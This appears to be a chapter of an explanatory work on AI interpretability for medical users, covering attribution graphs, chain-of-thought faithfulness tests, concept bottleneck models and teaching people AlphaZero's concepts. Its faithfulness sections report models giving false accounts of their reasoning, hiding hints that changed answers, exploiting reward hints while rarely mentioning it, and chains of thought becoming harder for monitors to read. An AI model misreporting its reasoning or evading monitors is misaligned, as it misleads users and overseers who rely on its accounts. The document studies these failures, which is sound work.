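*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaces a language model's blocks of hidden units with transcoders to build a "replacement model". A feature in its cross-layer transcoder can contribute directly to several later layers. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features led from one prompt to one answer.

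Suppose the prompt asks for the largest city in the country whose capital is Ottawa, and the model answers "Toronto". The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The researchers run the prompt through the model and record which features are active. Each becomes a node in the graph, along with the words of the prompt and the possible answers.
2. They add error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.
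3. They calculate the direct effect of each node on later ones, which is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If a feature for Ottawa has an activity of 4 and its connection to a feature for Canada has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to the Canada feature.
4. They remove nodes and links with little effect, since the full graph is too large to read.
5. People label the remaining features, group similar ones and work out the main route, perhaps from Ottawa to Canada to Toronto.
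6. They test the route by changing features. If they switch off the Canada feature, "Toronto" should become less likely. If they put an Australia feature in its place, the answer should move towards "Sydney".

The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a label alone, because it tests whether a feature affects the answer. A label only describes the texts in which the feature is active. Other researchers can do the attribution, labelling and intervention themselves with *circuit-tracer*, a free software package.

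The result looks a little like INSITE's chain from the barking to the cold, but a belief network's arrows are set before the patient arrives and apply to every patient, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. The fifth step also depends on judgement. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph, and two experts might group the features differently.

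### How much do the graphs capture?

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by their influence on the answer, that comes from features or words instead of error nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the total influence from the prompt to the answer that never passes through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Its own design scored highest, with 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, while one competing design scored 0.89 and 0.58.

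The two scores are consistent. If features account for 90% of the input at every step, a five-step route avoids error nodes only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A user could read every feature in such a graph and still miss about 40% of what led to the answer. Error nodes have no labels, so she also wouldn't know what she had missed.

These scores also don't show whether the graph is right about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same answer in another way. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests this more directly for models that generate images, by removing one source at a time in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation, which is 1 if the graph puts the sources in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one, was 0.69 for one version of the FLUX.1 image model, 0.64 for another and 0.57 for Stable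 Diffusion 3.5. The graphs therefore identify many of the important influences but put a good number in the wrong order. Image models work differently from language models, so these figures are only a rough guide to graphs like the one for Toronto.

An attribution graph leaves out some parts of a language model. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much each word draws on the words before it. The graph takes the attention pattern for the prompt as given, so it can show what information passed from "Ottawa" to the end of the sentence but not why the model drew on that word. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work, lists this limit and adds that graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an answer. It also reports that only about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. That figure is second-hand, and the researchers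 themselves judged what counted as satisfying.

A published graph of a simple behaviour, if it is roughly right, shows the method at its best. *Circuit Tracing* studied simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, so the findings no longer depend on one laboratory. But when Anthropic released the tools, it acknowledged that understanding of how AI works inside lags far behind progress in what it can do.

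For now, the readers of these graphs are researchers. In *DifFRACT*, a graph of an image model took 46 minutes on average to compute on a specialised chip, not counting the time to interpret it. A researcher who wants to know how a model answers one kind of question can spend that long and then follow up with interventions, but a doctor with a patient waiting can't. Even with a faster computer, someone would still have to pick out the few routes that matter to the doctor, as BANTER does when it shows about five paths for each finding, and put them into medical terms. Unlike BANTER's builders, they would have to work with labels that may be wrong and routes that may lead through an error node.

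## Does a language model's own account of its reasoning solve the problem?

A doctor can ask a language model why it gave bronchitis as a likely diagnosis. She will probably get a fluent paragraph about smoking, breathlessness and a clear X-ray, in the terms a lung specialist would use. Nobody has to label any hidden units first.

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN looked up the rule it was applying and printed it. A language model keeps no list of steps to look up. It answers "why?" the way it produces all its text, by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. That calculation can draw on internal states from earlier in the conversation, including those that led to the diagnosis, but it doesn't have to. The answer is therefore a reconstructive explanation, and its fluency is not evidence that it accurately describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

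### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace how features lead from a prompt to an answer, to find out how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes that run in parallel:

| Route | What its features respond to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
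| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the graph showed no sign of carrying.

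An attribution graph misses part of the computation, so it can't prove that no carrying took place. But the researchers confirmed that the last-digit route affects answers. In one test, the model had to add 36 to a year ending in 9 to complete the date of a journal article. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until the sums were right, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

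The model can describe the schoolbook method correctly, so it evidently has some representation of it. In that sense it contains a model of expertise, but it did not use the method for this sum. Unlike Clancey's NEOMYCIN, a language model can describe any strategy that appears often enough in its training text, whether or not it follows that strategy.

The model's account of carrying is still a good justification, because it shows that 95 is correct, but it would mislead someone looking for the cause of a mistake. If the rough estimate had been 87 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer you get if you forget to carry. A developer who believed the model's account would try to fix a carrying step that might not exist.

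A language model can give a false account of its reasoning, so asking it for one can't replace examining the model. People misreport their reasons too, as the shoppers with the stockings did.

The model's account was more accurate in a medical example, where it named a concept that influenced its answer. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely choice became decreased appetite, which fits a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

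For another patient, with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model chose to ask about chest pain and gave a careful rationale about telling heart conditions apart. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared the conditions at all. The two rationales are equally convincing, so a doctor who sees only the text cannot tell which one to believe.

### Reasoning written before the answer

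A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so text it writes before an answer can influence that answer, but an explanation it writes afterwards cannot. Researchers call the earlier text a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. If a model working out a dose writes that 70 kg at 5 mg per kg makes 350 mg, it can use the 350 in its next step. A chain of thought is therefore closer to a trace than an explanation given afterwards is.

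Writing a step down doesn't guarantee that the model performed it or used it. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems that it had to solve in writing, and compared the text with the graphs:

- One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its text implied.
- Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.
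- In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer as 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 ÷ 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

The third case is the most worrying for a doctor. If she mentions that she suspects cancer, the model might start from her suspicion and write an argument for it, which would look like independent support.

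Many researchers nonetheless treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a year of papers that used the technique and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI presented it as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Planting a hint

Researchers who study language models usually call fidelity "faithfulness". Since a model's actual reasoning is hard to observe, most tests look for its effects on the answers. The most common test has four steps:

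1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4.

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint with questions on academic subjects. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of candour. In another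 experiment, training led models to exploit hints increasingly often to earn rewards, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement.

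The choice of judge matters a lot. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method accepted any text that contained telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
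| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's data include this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The second row shows why the judges disagree. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a user who reads the argument would underestimate how much the professor's opinion mattered. A single faithfulness rate for a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and which judge produced it.

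Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the models had instructions to select exactly one answer, so brevity may account for some of it. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

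Hints in real use are often less obvious than an answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models by giving them information about what the user was likely to prefer. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The model either received a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from raw material such as messages. This information came either in the user's own message or through a tool, as if the model had looked up the user's files.

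The judge counted only statements that the model had decided to tailor its answer, not mere mentions of the preference. All 15 models made such statements less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

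These figures may overstate how much the models left out. Between 43% and 58% of the answers in each condition took the side the user preferred, but each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference without being influenced by it. In that case, there would have been no tailoring to disclose. The researchers excluded questions on which a model took a firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

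Faithfulness can also fail without a planted hint. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

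*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test is too strict. A network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account, so a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being false. The objection is fair for small influences, which any readable explanation has to omit. It is less convincing when the hint reversed the answer, because a doctor would want to know about that influence most.

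### When the model has to write it down

A better defence of written reasoning is that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results, which people can read. A hint such as "the answer is A" need not appear in the reasoning, because the model can use it without writing anything, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers used mathematics questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple choices, so the model could not just guess. The researchers then added one of 131 clues. If the model now got the question right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

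Some clues were puzzles. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches, and a reply says the target answer is 4 more than the original length. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the answer is 15. METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything. The three simple hints that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial by this measure.

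METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could use only by reasoning in writing. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing its main steps nor mentioning the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's. METR would accept a chain of thought in which the model claims to have seen the numbers in a dream, as long as it shows how it calculated the answer from them. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

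Another language model then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and tried to detect whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of the cases and raised a false alarm in about 4% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial. So a chain of thought can reveal that something odd happened even if its account of what happened is false.

METR deliberately used unnatural prompts because the models often ignored the clues otherwise, and these prompts may have made the models mention clues more than usual. The result is also more useful to a developer than to a doctor, because a developer can search thousands of chains of thought for one kind of misconduct, and a suspicious gap is enough to start an investigation. A doctor needs the actual reason for one diagnosis, so "I saw it in a dream" would not help her, even if complete arithmetic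 followed.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026), an informal study of 11 models, found a similar contrast. The simple hints gave the answer directly, while the hard ones hid it in a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. With simple hints, the models' rate of choosing the hinted answer without mentioning the hint was 3 to 38 percentage points higher than their rate of choosing that answer with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. With hard hints, the difference was never more than about 5 points.

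Dhoot also found that which tasks are hard depends on the model. Most needed to write out their work to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may be able to do more without writing out their work, and the protection that METR found would then cover fewer tasks. Models in Dhoot's tests usually wrote out the steps even when they could have skipped them, but he warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the company's previous model.

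This suggests that a doctor can trust written reasoning more for some tasks than for others. Calculating a dose that depends on weight, kidney function and two other drugs may take several written steps, and she can check each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised pre-eclampsia from a short description without writing any steps, so any reasoning it wrote for that task would be harder to rely on.

### What a model can put into words

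Even a model trained to be candid could report only those internal states that can influence its words in the right way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that people can report only the small part of their brain activity that enters a shared "workspace". The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

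The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. Apart from some rescaling, the score is

score of a word = w · (J h)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one layer. J is a table of how strongly each of those numbers affects the final layer, at the current word and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. w is the pattern that makes the final layer produce the word being scored, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means that the state would tend to make the model use that word at some point, even if not immediately.

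To answer one prompt, a model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model would therefore be right to mention a spider if asked how it got 8.

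The reportable part of the model's state is small. The researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express in a few words and the part that it can't. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped in a different one before it answered. Swapping only the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the large part.

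The model can also use information that doesn't pass through the part it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In one experiment, the model continues a text and breaks its lines at about the right width, which requires some measure of line length. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, but they do appear when someone asks for the length of a line, and the model answers 46. Changing the counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changes that answer to 65 but doesn't affect where the model breaks its lines. So if the model explained a line break by saying that the line had reached 46 characters,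 the number could be correct but come from a state that played no part in the decision.

The addition case may have a similar cause, but the evidence on arithmetic is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would calculate them. In other tests, however, swapping one number word for another often failed to change the result. Either the model handles small numbers outside the reportable part, or the lens does not capture how the model represents them.

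Unlike sparse autoencoders, the lens produces words from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to guess a label. But it is approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, which excludes many medical terms. A high score also doesn't show that the model used the concept. "Spanish" scored highly even while the model was continuing the passage, when exchanging it made no difference. A doctor can't test "bronchitis" by exchanging it inside the model, but she can enter the case twice, once with her own suspicion and once without it.

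## Should the system, the explanation or the user change?

Researchers have tried three ways to help a doctor who can't follow how a program reached its answer. They have changed the program so that it works in a way she can follow, kept the program as it is but explained its answer better, and taught her to think about the problem in terms closer to the program's.

### Changing how the system works

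The most direct change is to replace the calculation with one that looks more like human judgement, as MYCIN's builders did with certainty factors. Henrion and colleagues report that, in a simple case Wise studied in 1986, certainty factors responded to evidence about half as strongly as they should have, and in a quarter of cases they moved belief in the wrong direction. Wise also compared six ways of handling uncertainty. Most did well when the evidence was strong and consistent, but when it was weak or conflicting, which is when a doctor most needs help, the ones not based on probability sometimes did no better than guessing.

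The team behind PATHFINDER, which diagnoses diseases of the lymph nodes, tried rules, certainty factors and another non-probabilistic scheme as well as probability. When the team switched the program to probability, the expert judging its diagnoses noticed the improvement at once, without knowing which scheme it was using. The team therefore had good reason to keep the probabilities, but it could still change the order of the questions.

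Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues described this change in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy* (1986). A program that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty quickly may ask ones that cut across the disease groups pathologists think in. PATHFINDER could instead work down a hierarchy of these groups, as a pathologist would, but this was somewhat less efficient.

An invented example shows how large the cost might be. Diseases A and B are benign, with probabilities of 50% and 20%. Diseases C and D are malignant, with probabilities of 20% and 10%. Suppose a single yes-or-no question about the tissue can separate any of these diseases from the others. One of the fastest plans asks whether it is A, then whether it is C, and then whether it is B or D. Half the patients need one question, 20% need two and 30% need three, so the average is

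0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.8 questions

If the first question is whether the disease is benign or malignant, the plan always takes two questions, an average of 0.2 more per patient than the fast plan. But the pathologist recognises the reason for every question. In the fast plan, the last question compares a benign disease with a malignant one only because those two are left.

The reason is also true, because the program really does choose the question to separate the two groups. Clancey had to change MYCIN's reasoning for the same purpose. This justifies an extra look at a slide, but it would not justify an extra biopsy. The hierarchy also means that PATHFINDER can summarise the evidence for and against infectious or malignant diseases as a class, instead of going through about 60 diseases one by one. But it explains only the choice of questions, not the diagnosis itself, which still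 depends on more than 75,000 probabilities.

Cynthia Rudin wants builders to go further. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that models for such decisions should be readable from the start. One of her examples is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

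- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret. A defendant's lawyer can read the list in a minute and object that it penalizes defendants for being young, or that it predicts arrests rather than crimes. These objections may be right, since a readable model isn't necessarily a good one, but the lawyer can see what to challenge.

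Rudin argues against explaining a complex model afterwards partly on the logical ground that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the model. If the explanation is right only 90% of the time, the user doesn't know when it is wrong. This criticism is fair to a tree like TREPAN's, which imitates a whole network, but less fair to an explanation of one case that is incomplete yet correct about what would change the answer.

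She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and previous offences. The pneumonia study supports her, since its readable additive model lost little or no accuracy. Readable models can be more work to build, because finding a short list of rules that predicts well can take a lot of computing and knowledge of the field. The argument is also harder to apply to images, because a doctor would learn nothing from a short rule about the brightness of a single pixel.

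### Making a network predict named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise for such cases. It is a neural network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then reaches its conclusion from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint.

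For a chest X-ray, the last step might be

risk of cancer = g(3 × mass + 1 × fluid − 2)

where g is the logistic function from the first section, and "mass" and "fluid" are the network's estimates that the image shows each of these. The weights are invented. If the network estimates 0.8 for a mass and 0.4 for fluid, the total is 0.8 and the risk is 69%. A doctor who sees that the supposed mass is only the shadow of a rib can set that estimate to 0, and the risk falls to 17%. She could not make this correction in an ordinary network, where no hidden unit has the name "mass".

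On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 species of bird, their error rates were roughly 20% to 24%, compared with about 17% or 18% for an ordinary network. Somebody also had to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, which an ordinary network does not require.

A more serious problem is that the concept estimates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, can leak information about things other than the concepts. Suppose the network gives 0.90 for a mass if the patient was lying down for the X-ray, as very ill patients often are, and 0.95 if he was standing. The doctor reads both as "there is a mass". But if the step after the concepts is flexible enough, it can learn to treat the two numbers quite differently, and the predicted risk would then depend on the patient's position, which isn't on the doctor's list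 of concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concepts carry such extra information, and that the natural remedies did not fully remove it. A simple remedy is to round each concept estimate to yes or no before the network uses it. If accuracy then drops a lot, the network was either relying on leaked information or legitimately using the uncertainty in the estimates, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

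Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced much of the leakage to concept lists that were too short for the task (*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022). With two changes to the design, their models predicted about as well as leaky ones and responded much better when a person corrected a concept. But one of the changes gives the network a separate channel for whatever the named concepts miss. The doctor knows that the channel exists but can't read what passes through it.

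### Changing the explanation

Builders may be unable to change a system or unwilling to give up any of its accuracy. Wick and his colleagues therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that requires its own knowledge. Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, builds a new line of reasoning to the conclusion that an expert system has already reached (*Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, 1992).

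One of their examples concerns a concrete dam under an excessive load. There are four findings: broken drainage pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high water pressure pushing up from below, and a dam that is sliding downstream. The expert system concludes that soil is eroding from under the dam. In outline, and following the description by Lacave and Díez, REX then works like this:

1. The expert system passes on clues about its reasoning, such as the findings it used and its conclusion.
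2. A filter decides which clues the explanation has to respect.
3. REX searches a separate body of knowledge, written for explaining, for a line of argument that connects the clues to the conclusion.
4. Another part of the program puts the argument into English.

In the resulting story, erosion broke the pipes, the broken pipes slowed the drainage, the trapped water pushed the dam upwards, and the dam began to slide. An engineer can check each link against what she knows about dams. The expert system does not have to contain this chain of causes, and it may have processed the findings in a different order.

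This approach keeps the expert system that protects the dam as accurate as it was, and the builders can rewrite an explanation for the dam's owner without changing the system. But they have to build a second body of knowledge and revise it whenever the expert system changes.

Wick and his colleagues defended the approach by pointing out that people explain themselves in the same way. Their main argument, according to Lacave and Díez, was that someone who has solved a problem does not recount every step, and may add arguments that played no part in the solution. This is correct, but it also counts against the approach, because the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right likewise gave reasons that had played no part in their choice.

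A plausible story can therefore hide an error. Suppose the expert system has a faulty rule that attributes trouble in any dam more than 50 years old to erosion. This dam is 60 years old, and the rule determines the conclusion. Unless the filter passes on the dam's age, REX will find the same chain from erosion to sliding, and the engineer will read a sound argument that doesn't mention age. The conclusion may be right for this dam but wrong for the next old one, and REX may again find a plausible story to support it.

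Sember and Zukerman, whose "concocted" explanations of belief networks share this weakness, reported that the explanations seemed to satisfy users with different levels of knowledge about probability. They give no details of any trial. Even if users were satisfied, the objection would stand, because a good story about the dam would also satisfy the engineer.

A better answer is to test the story against the system. Someone can remove the findings the story mentions, singly and in groups, and rerun the system. If it still diagnoses erosion when the pipes, drainage and dam's position are all normal, those findings are not why it reached its conclusion. They can then change facts the story leaves out, such as the dam's age. If that reverses the conclusion, the story omitted something important.

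Sember and Zukerman's formula allows an exact version of this check. It adds up each rival's effect on belief in a hypothesis, and the sign of the total gives the direction of the change. In their main example, one rival contributes −0.0113 and the other +0.0004. Ignoring the second rival changes the total by only about 4%, so an explanation can leave it out harmlessly. In their variation on the example, the contributions are −0.0095 and +0.0095, which cancel. Leaving out the second rival would now wrongly imply that belief fell, so the longer explanation has to bring it back.

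Another check is to give the explaining program wrong conclusions and count how often it finds a convincing story for them. For example, an expert system might be right 90% of the time, and REX might find a convincing story for 95% of the system's correct conclusions. If REX also finds one for 90% of the wrong conclusions, then by Bayes' theorem a convincing story raises the chance that the system is right only from 90% to 90.5%. If it finds one for just 30% of the wrong conclusions, the chance rises to about 97%. An engineer who doesn't know how often REX finds convincing stories for wrong conclusions can't tell how much confidence a story should give her.

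Some reconstructions deserve more trust. The four steps from the barking dog to Harry's cold were also separate from the calculation, but Henrion and Druzdzel had proved that the signs along such a path cannot give the wrong direction. When there is no such proof, as with REX, the builders have to run the tests.

### Changing the user

Some changes to the user take little time. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two ways of teaching people to use Bayes' theorem. One group learned to put probabilities into the formula, and the other learned to turn them into counts of people or events. The group that learned to use counts did better straight away and kept the skill longer.

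With counts, the doctor can work out her breathless patient's chance of bronchitis with almost no calculation. Of 100 patients, ten have bronchitis and eight of those are breathless, while 18 of the other 90 are breathless too. So eight of the 26 breathless patients have bronchitis, or 31%, and she no longer needs an explanation of why the answer isn't 80%.

It is much harder to teach someone a concept that no person has yet formed. Strong chess programs may have such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. A bottleneck of human concepts might therefore discard part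 of what makes the network play well.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people such concepts instead. AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better than any human. The researchers treated a concept as a pattern across the network's hidden units and looked for new ones in four steps:

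1. They took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably involve something the program learned late.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered, and found a pattern, with as few units as possible, that was stronger along the preferred continuation.
3. They tested whether they could teach the pattern to a much earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. The earlier version studied some positions that shared the pattern and took a test on others. This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the candidates.
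4. They kept a pattern only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts survived. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

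| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles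 before the lesson and two of the four after it.

The gains are promising, but Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the cause is unclear. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, a possibility the researchers raise. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since each player saw only a few and the researchers assigned them to the two tests at random. To separate these explanations, other grandmasters could study the same number of AlphaZero's positions chosen at random. The researchers made this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones.

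They also report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average is still well above zero, but results from four players and 13 concepts can only show that this kind of teaching may be possible, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept.

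Chess is also an unusually safe place to learn from a machine, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that a player who agrees with it more often has almost certainly improved. A doctor has no such assurance. Learning to predict the pneumonia models' answers would have wrongly taught her that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. Someone needs to check a network's concepts against patients' outcomes before anyone teaches them to doctors.

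### New words for a network's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because nobody had words for the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly about manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for coining new words for a network's concepts, because a familiar label encourages people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. If researchers labelled a feature "tuberculosis-M", with M for machine, the label would remind a doctor that the feature may also respond to old scars or to one hospital's X-ray equipment.

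Hewitt and his co-authors argue that new words are useful even if existing ones can describe anything at sufficient length, because long descriptions are awkward to repeat and hard to combine with other ideas. Anyone who had to do without the word "house" would notice this. Medicine has many such words, including "pre-eclampsia", which replaces a paragraph and gives doctors a concept they can build on.

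Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

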